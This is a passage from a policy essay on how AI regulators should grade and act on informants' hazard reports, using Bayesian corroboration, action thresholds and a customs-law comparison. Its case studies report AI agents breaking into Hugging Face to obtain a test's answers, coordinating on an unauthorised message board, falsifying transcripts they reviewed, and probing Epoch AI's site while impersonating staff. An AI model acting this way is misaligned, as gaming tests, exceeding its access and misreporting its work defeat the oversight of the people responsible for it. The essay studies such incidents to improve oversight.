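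A large shareholder's report isn't necessarily against its own interest either. If Anthropic is worth $965 billion, Google's projected stake is worth about $132 billion, and a 5% fall would cost Google $6.6 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If a restriction on Anthropic sent a tenth of that business to Google's own models at a 40% profit margin, Google would gain about $2.7 billion a year and recover its loss in under three years, ignoring any lost hosting income. Unless Google can show that it expects to lose overall, a regulator should treat its report on Anthropic as a rival's complaint.

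## How much does corroboration add?

When a regulator doubts one informant's report, another report can add a lot, but only if its author would probably have stayed silent had there been no hazard.

At a base rate of 5%, one report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the probability of a hazard to about 17%. A second report with the same ratio raises it to about 46% if the second informant reached its conclusion independently, but leaves it at 17% if that informant is repeating the first one's claim.

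Most pairs of reports fall between full independence and pure copying. Suppose a second source sometimes copies an existing report. The rest of the time, it judges independently and reports 80% of real hazards and 20% of supposed hazards that aren't real.

| How often the newcomer copies | Likelihood ratio of its report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 46% |
| 10% of the time | 2.9 | 38% |
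| 25% of the time | 2.1 | 31% |
| 50% of the time | 1.5 | 24% |
| Always | 1 | 17% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the extra report is copied removes about a quarter of what it would have added. Copying raises the rate at which the new reporter confirms false alarms from 20% to 28%, while the rate for real hazards barely changes, from 80% to 82%.

### How reports come to depend on each other

In the simplest case, the reports share a source. If a former employee of a lab talks to a short seller, a journalist and a rival developer, and all three write to the regulator, their letters all rest on one witness's account. Two customers who have never spoken to each other can also make the same mistake if both ran the same faulty test.

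Informants who research a developer separately may still raise false alarms together if they share a motive. Two funds with short positions in the same developer, for example, both profit when its share price falls. If they always hold their positions at the same time, and always make an accusation when they do, the second fund's accusation adds no evidence.

A rival might also brief a developer's customers and encourage them to complain. Suppose it briefs ten. Each checks its own records, then complains in 20% of cases where the hazard is real and 5% of cases where it isn't, so a complaint is four times as likely if the hazard is real. If two complain, the regulator might multiply their ratios and get 16. But the other eight checked and didn't complain, and counting them reduces the ratio to about 4, the same as for one complaint alone. The regulator should therefore ask the rival whom it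 briefed.

Press coverage brings in new tips, some from people with their own evidence and some from people who have only read the story. A regulator can tell them apart if a tipster provides a record dated before publication, or a detail that the regulator knows but the newspaper didn't print.

Corroboration adds more when the sources have opposed interests, for much the same reason as in Milgrom and Roberts' work on competing parties. An investor that would lose money from a warning and a rival that would gain from it have few reasons to tell the same lie.

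### When two accusers are worth no more than one

Agreement between informants can mislead even if they have never met. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who has several opportunities to commit an offence, each with a different witness. Nobody has proof, so a judge convicts if the reports make it likely enough that the person committed at least one offence. Witnesses prefer to tell the truth, but some may also want a conviction for private reasons. Accusers suffer retaliation if the judge doesn't convict.

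Suppose a developer owes each of two customers a safety test of the version it sells them, and the regulator acts only if both complain. If the penalty is severe, the developer may skip one test but won't risk skipping both. A cheated customer will therefore expect the other to have no real grievance, which means its own complaint will probably fail and bring retaliation.

Suppose the developer skips one customer's test in 40% of cases, and is equally likely to cheat either customer. A cheated customer complains half the time, and one that wasn't cheated complains 10% of the time because it wants a refund. When a cheated customer complains, the other wasn't cheated, so there is only a 10% chance that it complains too. When a customer that wasn't cheated complains, there is a 25% chance that the other was, which raises the chance of a second complaint to 20%. A false complaint is therefore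 twice as likely to be corroborated as a true one.

Both customers complain in 5% of cases with a skipped test and 1% of cases without one. The two complaints together therefore have a likelihood ratio of 5, the same as one complaint would have if the developer had only one customer. A regulator that treated the complaints as independent would multiply 5 by 5 and use 25.

The ratio then falls further as customers respond to these odds, because cheated customers complain less and the others complain more. Pei and Strulovici prove that as the punishment grows very large compared with the gain from offending, reports become almost uninformative and offences become common. If reports barely change the judge's beliefs, the judge can convict only when an offence already seemed almost likely enough to justify conviction before anyone reported it. With a single witness, a large punishment instead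 makes reports highly informative and offences rare.

They propose several remedies:

- **Judge each offence separately.** The judge asks how likely each particular offence is, and convicts if the likeliest one passes the threshold. Witnesses then gain nothing by coordinating. The drawback is that the judge may convict someone who is less likely to be guilty of anything than someone who goes free.
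- **Reduce the punishment.** At intermediate levels, one report is sometimes enough to convict. Fewer people offend, but those who do have more victims.
- **Reduce the number of potential victims.** This suits an employer that can give a manager fewer direct subordinates. An AI regulator can hardly limit how many customers a developer has.
- **Pay a witness who makes an accusation alone.** The payment offsets the retaliation, but it costs public money and invites collusion. Making the silent witnesses pay for it works poorly, because it gives them a new reason to join any accusation.

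Their later work is less definite about the best rule. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2021) finds that convicting people for "at least one" offence lowers the maximum number of crimes a person commits but raises the expected frequency of crime. In a January 2021 draft, the best rule depends on the circumstances.

The model fits breaches that each affect one customer. It fits a flaw in a widely used AI system much less well, because a customer that sees the flaw can expect others to see it too. Hard evidence also removes much of the problem. The problem is greatest for a regulator that waits for two or three unsupported complaints before it looks at any of them.

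### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much more two sets of records can prove than two sets of statements.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's infrastructure. The company didn't know who was responsible or which model the system used. Admitting a break-in could have driven customers away, which was good reason to believe one had happened. Investigators could check more than 17,000 logged events, and Hugging Face had informed law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. The company also said that commercial labs' models had refused to analyse the attack, while an open-weight model had done the job. It had a commercial interest in that claim because its business depends on distributing open models.

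OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account in its own investigation. The public notice mentioned none of these details, so OpenAI couldn't have learned them from it.

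A match like that is extremely strong evidence. Even if a regulator had put the chance that OpenAI was responsible at one in a thousand, a match that would arise by coincidence once in a million would raise that chance to 99.9%.

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. The admission is credible because OpenAI had a lot to lose by making it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging the company under the main US computer crime law. But the same announcement described the models' hacking abilities as state of the art, which may have impressed some customers.

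The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face. OpenAI's later report fits both routes into one sequence. The mismatch was mildly reassuring, because companies that had agreed on a story beforehand would probably have removed it.

After that, the two accounts became less independent. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for security work and contributed to the detailed reconstruction that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that there had been no malicious intent. That statement may well be right, but a regulator should give it less weight than the logs.

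The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from logs that the agents had left on an outside system and matched them with its own platform logs. Because the actions all come from these two sets of records, each one isn't a separate piece of corroboration. The timeline is credible because the two sets agree.

Both companies also stated that the agents had been trying to steal the answers to ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face could tell from its logs what the agents did, but the best evidence of why they did it was in OpenAI's transcripts, so the companies' agreement about the motive added very little. Outside reviewers who read those transcripts in August concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

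The agents had launched the attack from an application on the cloud platform Modal. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet, and that Modal's platform wasn't compromised. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* adds that the attack affected no other customer's work. Modal needed its customers to believe this, and much of the evidence was in its own systems. OpenAI later agreed, but its account partly quoted Modal. None of these accounts names the customer, who had the clearest reason to dispute Modal's version.

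On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an anonymous source who tied the application to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. Hugging Face issued a correction the next day. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face explained that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, and that ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved in OpenAI's test. The anonymous source may have relied on that label, which didn't show who was responsible for the application.

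The correction also weakened a claim about what the agents had reached. Hugging Face originally said that five datasets contained solutions to the test, in wording preserved in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In the corrected version, it says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection. Axios had quoted the original wording a day earlier. A regulator that counted Hugging Face, Axios and a forum post as three sources would still have had two for the original claim after Hugging Face, the only real source, changed its account. Hugging Face gained little by making the correction, which is a reason to trust it.

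OpenAI's August report contains more damaging admissions. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff linked it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May. Outsiders could hardly have discovered either fact, and neither makes OpenAI look better. However, OpenAI's claim that the safeguards in its public products would have caught the behaviour needs outside support, because it is reassuring and comes from OpenAI's own tests.

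Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, provided some outside support for other parts of the account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, for which they took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

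The reviewers made their own judgements, but they relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings emerged only after OpenAI provided more complete data. The reviewers also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse the records, and it repeatedly left out evidence and made errors. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

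OpenAI could redact non-public information from the review, and the reviewers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. OpenAI drew on their findings when writing its own report, which they didn't see before publication. A regulator therefore can't treat the two documents as independent confirmation of each other, or use the review to confirm what OpenAI said about its staff's decisions in June.

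A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the review argued that a neutral body should have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. METR has similarly called for outside experts who can run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

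### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

The evidence from a smaller incident in October 2026 splits in the same way. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs. During an outside evaluation of how well AI agents follow their developers' intentions, agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. Epoch reports that the agents accessed no private data.

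Epoch's server logs can show what the agents requested and what the site sent back. The evaluator's records should show what instructions the agents had and whether anyone meant them to contact a real website. The two accounts therefore corroborate each other only where their evidence overlaps, mainly on the times and content of the requests.

Both organisations would also prefer that no private data had leaked, because Epoch doesn't want to look insecure and an evaluator doesn't want to have caused a breach. If both said that none had leaked, a regulator should still compare the server logs with the agents' transcripts, where any stolen data would probably appear. If both said that the agents impersonated staff, their agreement would deserve more weight, because an evaluator has no obvious reason to invent that.

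### Which corroboration should count most?

The figures below are invented. They start from the 17% probability reached after one report with a ratio of 4, and assume that each new piece of evidence is independent of that report. They also show what the regulator should conclude if it looks for the evidence and doesn't find it.

| Corroboration | How often it appears if the hazard is real | How often if it isn't | Probability if it appears | Probability if it doesn't |
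|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records held by a third party | 90% | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| The accused company's admission | 30% | 0.5% | 93% | 13% |
| Reproduction by a neutral tester | 80% | 4% | 81% | 4% |
| A second insider | 40% | 5% | 63% | 12% |
| A second interested outsider | 80% | 60% | 22% | 10% |

**Records held by a third party** come first because somebody with no stake usually made them before the dispute began. They can also clear a company, which an informant's word rarely does. The options records that SEC staff obtained about Madoff were third-party records. A cloud company that owns a large share of the lab doesn't count as a third party, but its logs are still better evidence than its opinions, particularly if they match records that somebody else holds.

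**An admission by the accused company** is nearly as strong, but the lack of one means little, since most companies with something to hide won't admit it. Even OpenAI's admission established whose agents had broken in but not what they had been trying to do.

**Reproduction by a neutral tester** should rank first among forms of corroboration when the hazard is a capability that nobody has yet misused, because there may be no records of harm to find. The tester should rerun the informant's tests and also design its own, since repeating a flawed test will produce the same wrong answer.

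A second insider adds the most corroboration when they work in a different team and saw different evidence. Two engineers who heard about a problem at the same meeting are close to being one source. An insider who can point to a document may be worth more than the table suggests, because the regulator can then demand it.

**A second interested outsider** adds the least, even when independent. With these figures, seven or eight independent rivals would together add as much as a second insider. That many would be hard to find because AI developers follow the same news and hire each other's staff.

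## How should a regulator grade a report and act on it?

A regulator should estimate how likely a hazard is separately from deciding how to respond. The right response depends on the probability, on what the response costs and on how much harm it would prevent. A regulator that treats the two decisions as one may do nothing because a claim is "probably false", even though a hazard that is only 7% likely can be well worth an inspection.

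### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *B* the harm that a response would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the response, including the cost to the developer and its users. The regulator incurs *C* either way, so acting is worthwhile on average if *pB* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*B*

Suppose each response below would avert $50 million of harm.

| Response | Cost | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
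|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for one record | $0.01 million | 0.02% |
| Inspect | $0.2 million | 0.4% |
| Commission neutral tests | $0.5 million | 1% |
| Switch off one feature | $4 million | 8% |
| Suspend the model | $20 million | 40% |

A rival's bare claim, which left the probability at 7% in the earlier example, therefore justifies an inspection. Adding genuine logs raised the probability to 76%, which justifies a suspension. If the rival might have forged the logs, the probability was 35%, which is too low for a suspension, so the regulator should authenticate them first.

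The inspection threshold is slightly too low, because an inspection averts harm only if it leads to further action. If a perfect inspection leads to a $20 million suspension whenever the hazard is real, it saves $30 million in those cases, and the threshold rises from 0.4% to about 0.7%, so a claim at 7% still warrants inspection.

A suspension may also fail to stop the harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where somebody could halt a running AI agent, including the model, the agent's connections to other services and the servers it runs on. Different companies often control these places, and an agent cut off at one may keep running through another. If a suspension would avert only half the harm, its threshold doubles from 40% to 80%.

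Even at 76%, inspecting before suspending the model can be the better choice. Suspending at once is worth $18 million on average (76% of $50 million, minus $20 million). Inspecting first, and suspending only if a reliable inspection confirms the hazard, is worth $22.6 million because it avoids needless suspensions. Suspending at once becomes better if a real hazard has more than about a 20% chance of doing its damage before the inspectors finish.

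Perez describes a case from June 2026 in which the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models, after somebody demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore access worldwide until 1 July. An order aimed at some users was therefore as disruptive as a full suspension. Anthropic also argued that other public models had comparable abilities. If that was right, *B* was small, because anyone who wanted those abilities could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but a regulator could have tested the other models.

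### When there are too few inspectors

The base rate in these examples is 5%, so almost every allegation meets the threshold for an inspection. No regulator has enough staff to inspect them all, so regulators have to rank the reports. A sensible measure is the harm a regulator can expect to avert per day of inspectors' time.

| Report | Probability | Harm averted if real | Expected harm averted | Inspector-days | Per day |
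|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | 5 | $0.30 million |
| B | 7% | $50 million | $3.5 million | 20 | $0.18 million |
| C | 2% | $400 million | $8 million | 40 | $0.20 million |

With 45 inspector-days available, the regulator should take A and C, even though B is more likely to be true than C. With 25 days, C doesn't fit, so the regulator should take A and B.

The report with the strongest evidence should not always get the next inspection. If the evidence already supports a 95% probability that the hazard is real, another visit is unlikely to change the decision. The regulator should act on the evidence it has and use its staff where they would do more good.

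Ranking reports requires a common severity scale, which AI regulators lack. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no standard classification of AI incidents, so two agencies could rank the same report very differently. An agency can at least publish its own scale. It should also reserve some inspectors for developers nobody has complained about. If inspections only followed tips, an inspected developer would know that someone had reported it and could work out who.

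### A procedure for each report

1. **The informant declares its interests.** A company or trader states under oath what it stands to gain or lose, including shares, short positions and when it plans to close them, contracts with the accused, competing products, and who paid for the research. The SEC's sworn form and the certification in section 505(q) supply much of the wording.

2. **Staff separate what the informant observed from what it inferred.** "The agent sent 4,000 requests to our server" is an observation. "The lab has lost control of its agents" is an inference, and the requests might support it or might have an innocent explanation. Anything the informant heard from somebody else goes in a third category. Staff then grade each claim separately.

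3. **The regulator asks for records it can check.** For a test, that means the model version, the prompts, the settings, the dates and every run, including those that found nothing.

4. **The regulator orders the developer to preserve evidence.** This order should come before the developer learns the details of the accusation. Sidhu and colleagues would keep records of what users and agents did and of changes to agents' permissions, and also the organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards the developer had documented. Preservation should also come before any shutdown if time allows, since Perez warns that cutting the power can corrupt the logs.

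5. **The accused replies.** It needs to know the specific claims, but not necessarily who made them. Its reply is interested testimony too, so its records should count for much more than its assurances.

6. **The regulator chooses a response.** It starts with the cheapest one that would avert most of the harm, and recalculates as evidence arrives. For emergency orders, Perez recommends that each one state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that it is necessary, and set the conditions for resuming. The affected companies should also get a prompt review.

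7. **Staff record how each claim turned out.** "Upheld", "refuted" and "unresolved" need separate entries, because an unresolved claim says little about the informant's reliability.

The last step eventually replaces invented reporting rates with real ones. Suppose a regulator expects 7% of a rival's bare claims to prove true, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 past reports. If it then resolves 12 of the rival's claims and upholds three, its new estimate is (1.4 + 3)/32, or about 14%. If it upholds none, the estimate falls to about 4%. The estimate moves slowly, which is reasonable after only 12 claims. The estimate would be misleading if staff had checked only the claims that already looked strong.

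### Three invented reports

All three cases use a base rate of 5%, potential harm of $50 million and the thresholds above.

Suppose a fund reports that a listed AI lab released a model without a required evaluation, citing a former employee and calling the lab reckless. The fund declares that it paid the former employee, holds a $30 million short position and intends to close most of it within days. Staff set "reckless" aside as an opinion. If such funds allege a missing evaluation in 60% of cases where it is missing and 50% of cases where it isn't, the allegation raises the probability that it is missing only from 5% to about 6%.

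But the law requires the evaluation, so a record should exist, and asking for it takes little effort. The lab sends an evaluation report and test logs dated before the release. If 95% of labs that ran the evaluation could produce these, and 5% of labs that skipped it could fake them, the probability that the lab skipped it drops to 0.3%, which is too low to justify an inspection. Staff close the fund's report and record the claim about the evaluation as refuted. They don't record that the fund lied, because the former employee may have misled it.

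A cloud partner reports that agents in a lab's test are connecting to outside machines. If the partner would lose money by reporting, its report has a likelihood ratio of 30, using the earlier figures, and the probability that the hazard is real rises to 61%. But the partner also declares that it sells a competing model. If it would gain overall from the lab's trouble, it counts as a rival, and the probability is only 7%.

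The regulator can make its first decision without working out the partner's net interest, which could take weeks. Blocking the agents' outside connections and pausing the test for three days would cost perhaps $1 million, which is worthwhile if the probability that the hazard is real is above 2%. The regulator orders both because agents that lose one route may find another. It also demands the partner's traffic logs, which gives the partner legal cover to hand them over. Because the partner's report is based on those logs, the regulator counts only the logs as evidence. If they are as strong as the rival's logs in the first example, they support a probability of 70%, and the regulator can extend the pause.

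Suppose a lab writes to the regulator a week before a rival's launch. The lab says that the new model, which it tested through a public preview, gives dangerous help with hacking, and it encloses one alarming batch of results. When the regulator asks for the complete record, the lab admits that it ran 20 batches but refuses to send the other 19. Based on the earlier figures, one batch selected from 20 supports a probability of at most 17%, and the refusal suggests a lower one.

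The regulator keeps the launch date and commissions neutral tests that take four days. Based on the earlier figures for such tests, the probability rises to 81% if they reproduce the hazard, and the regulator delays the launch. If they don't, the probability falls to 4% and the launch goes ahead. A 4% chance still justifies another inspection in principle, so the regulator returns the report to the ranking.

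### A customs law made for rivals' allegations

The US Enforce and Protect Act of 2015 lets companies formally accuse competitors of evading antidumping duties, the offence in the Island and Sigma case. Importers, unions, trade associations and American manufacturers of a similar product can file allegations. Customs officials must then meet deadlines set out in the U.S. Code's *Procedures for investigating claims of evasion of antidumping and countervailing duty orders*.

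| Decision | Deadline | Standard of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 15 business days after receiving the allegation | The information "reasonably suggests" evasion |
| Impose interim measures, such as cash deposits | 90 days after opening | "Reasonable suspicion" |
| Decide whether the importer evaded duties | 300 days after opening, or 360 in complicated cases | "Substantial evidence" |

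The standard rises with how burdensome the response is, as the action threshold implies it should, although Congress attached no probabilities to the words. It doesn't depend on motive, so a referral from another federal agency has to meet the same opening standard as a competitor's allegation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Secures Win Following First-Time Duty Evasion Filing with CBP* (2026) describes the first allegation the department filed itself, in August 2025. Customs upheld it against 14 importers in July 2026.

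Officials can visit factories. They can also draw conclusions against either side if it fails to cooperate with a request for information, which would be useful against a rival lab that withholds 19 batches of tests. eCFR's *Investigation Procedures* gives both sides ten days to rebut new facts on the record and requires officials to lift the interim measures if they find no evasion. Either side can also ask for a fresh review, then go to court.

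The results are fairly good. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *CBP Needs to Enhance its Monitoring and Tracking of the Outcomes* (2024) compared this procedure with an open portal through which anyone can report an import violation, using figures on underpaid duties for fiscal years 2019 and 2020.

| | Allegations | Confirmed | Revenue involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce and Protect Act | 278 | 83 (30%) | Nearly $298 million |
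| Open portal | 934 | 68 (7%) | More than $65 million |

So companies with a direct commercial interest did about four times as well as the general public. They may have known more about the trade, had better lawyers or taken more care with a formal filing. The comparison is also unfair to the portal, because the Inspector General found that staff recorded its outcomes badly and closed many allegations before they knew the result. An agency that does this can't carry out the feedback step. The portal's agency also couldn't report how much of the money from confirmed portal allegations it had recovered.

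From September 2016 to the end of fiscal 2021, customs processed about 490 allegations under the Act and opened 179 investigations, or 37%, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Investigation of Claims of Evasion of Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2024). If it opened the same share in 2019 and 2020 and confirmed 30% of allegations, about four in five investigations would have ended with a finding of evasion. This estimate is rough because the sources evidently count allegations differently. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Efforts Saw Big Increase in FY 2021, CBP Says* reports just 54 new allegations in 2021 and calls that an increase.

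A success rate near 80% should worry an AI regulator. If a 0.4% chance of finding a violation, or even a 5% chance, justifies an inspection, most inspections should find nothing. An agency that nearly always finds a violation is probably turning away weaker reports that it should have checked. A high rate is easier to justify for customs, since its full investigations last most of a year and the harm is lost revenue that it can often still collect.

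The program has continued to grow. HSToday's *CBP Uncovers Record $1 Billion in Duty Evasion* reports that customs issued 14 determinations in 2026 and identified more than $1 billion in additional duties, four times the annual average. Customs investigators inspected factories in five countries.

Customs weakened its 15-day deadline by writing a regulation that started the period when it acknowledged an allegation, not when the allegation arrived, so it could delay the start indefinitely. The US Court of International Trade held that this violated the statute, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CIT Rules Against CBP Regulations on EAPA Investigation Timelines*. An AI law should start the period automatically when a report arrives.

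Even a true 15 business days would be too slow for some AI hazards. OpenAI's agents started and finished their attack on Hugging Face within five days. Customs officials also have an easier question to answer, as the Sigma case showed. An AI agency could copy the customs system's rising standards of evidence and its duty to decide, but it would need preservation orders within hours and tests within days.

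### Two sets of proposals for AI

Perez wants the EU's AI Act to give more weight to evidence from *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, such as hospitals and banks. They often see failures before the provider does. At present, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. After a serious incident, it must tell the provider first.

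Perez proposes three changes. Deployers would get access to the provider's records of how it tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. If a deployer presented credible evidence that a system may need to be stopped, the authority would have to evaluate the system under Article 79 and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

Simultaneous reporting would help most by preserving evidence, because a provider that hears first has time to change the model or lose the logs before anyone orders it to keep them. The right to a decision would also give deployers a better reason to report, though Perez doesn't specify what counts as credible or how soon the authority must decide. A standard like the one customs uses to open an investigation, that the information "reasonably suggests" a hazard, would define what counts as credible.

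Deployers can also have self-interested reasons to report, perhaps because they want to escape an expensive contract. The Act provides a partial check on their sincerity, because a deployer that believes its own report has to stop using the system. An authority should therefore ask whether it has stopped. If a hospital reports a diagnostic tool as dangerous but keeps using it, the authority should ask why.

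The proposal covers high-risk systems, for which most obligations don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest. For general-purpose models, the Commission can already order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but no outsider can require it to consider doing so. If the provider refuses an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

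California's and New York's laws leave an even larger gap because, as Perez notes, neither specifies what the agency should do with a report it receives. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the Hugging Face incident to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, and near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but didn't. Its proposals would also require independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and specific rules on which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they had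 done so and share the lessons with the industry.

Near-miss reports would be especially useful for judging outsiders' claims. Serious harm is rare, so a regulator that counts only harm will take years to learn how often it occurs. With a record of near misses, the regulator could learn within months how often events such as agents escaping a test environment happen, and compare a rival's allegation with that rate.

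GovAI also suggests piloting *safe harbours*, which reduce or remove the penalty for a developer that reports early and candidly. Suppose a lab faces a $10 million fine for an incident that the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering on its own. Reporting would cost the lab $10 million, while staying silent would cost it $2 million on average, so it doesn't report. It would report if a safe harbour cut the fine for doing so to $1 million.

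Good reporting channels for outsiders would let the regulator offer a smaller fine reduction under the safe harbour and still get labs to report. If cloud partners and customers raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a lab that stayed silent would face an expected fine of $5 million, so it would come forward even if the reduced fine were $4 million. The protection should lapse once someone else reports the incident, since otherwise the lab could wait to see whether anyone does.

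### Objections to the procedure

Asking informants to declare their interests may frighten some of them away. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation was a deterrent in more than 40% of their 30 whistleblower cases, all of which involved people who reported anyway. The fear is probably stronger among people who stay silent. An engineer's declaration could list a job title, a share grant and a start date, which might be enough to identify the engineer if the declaration leaked.

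The low threshold for an inspection removes much of this difficulty. If somebody refuses to declare their interests, the regulator can give their report the same weight as a rival's, which leaves the probability at 7%, enough to justify an inspection. It needs a declaration only if it is considering a more expensive response based on that person's report. So the regulator can require companies and traders to declare their interests at the start, but let individuals report anonymously and answer questions about their interests later, through a lawyer if they prefer.

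Rivals might also file reports to delay a competitor's launch. When U.S. Customs and Border Protection consulted on its rules, one respondent feared that companies would use allegations to disrupt competitors' supply chains. The agency replied that it reviews the evidence carefully at each stage, but it has published no estimate of how many failed allegations companies made in bad faith.

The threshold offers some protection if the regulator counts the developer's losses. If an inspection would delay a launch by a week and cost the developer $7 million, its total cost is $7.2 million and the threshold rises to about 14%. A rival's bare claim, at 7%, would no longer justify the inspection. The regulator should then look for a check that doesn't interrupt the launch, such as tests on a preserved copy of the model.

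Trade secrets are harder to protect if the rival takes part in the case. Under the customs law, a company that makes an allegation becomes a party and can answer the importer's evidence. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) explains that in July 2023 a federal appeals court required it to give parties access, under protective orders, to the confidential business information behind its decisions. Importers need that access to defend themselves, but a rival AI lab doesn't need its competitor's training records to report a hazard. An AI regulator should therefore treat the rival as a witness and tell it only the outcome. Without the rival's help, the regulator will have to hire independent experts to spot misleading answers from the lab under investigation.

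The most awkward objection to the formula is that it seems to justify acting on any tip if the alleged disaster is large enough. If an informant says that a model could cause $1 trillion of damage, a $20 million suspension is worthwhile at a probability of 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Few regulators could confidently assign a lower probability than that, even to a claim in an unsupported email from a stranger.

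But anyone can claim a huge harm, and larger claims are surely less likely to be true. At a base rate of 5%, a reported $50 million hazard has an expected cost of $2.5 million. A claim of trillion-dollar harm has the same expected cost if only one in 400,000 such claims is true, which is enough to justify an inspection but far too little to justify a suspension. Nobody knows the real rate for disasters that have never happened. The regulator should therefore estimate *B* using its own severity scale and evidence of what the model can do, not the informant's figure.

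A regulator also has to consider its policy as a whole. If it received 100 such claims a year and suspended a model for each one, it would impose $2 billion in annual costs, and rivals would quickly learn what to write to get a competitor's model suspended.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because some very large hazards may be real, and a regulator that ignored every alarming claim would miss them. For $1 billion of harm, SB 53's figure for a catastrophe, the threshold for a suspension is 2%. A rival's claim, at 7%, would exceed that threshold with no supporting evidence. Inspecting first would still be better unless a real hazard had more than about a 27% chance of causing the disaster before the inspection ended. A regulator that can test a model within days will rarely face a risk that high, but one that needs several months might have to suspend a model with little evidence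 beyond a competitor's claim.
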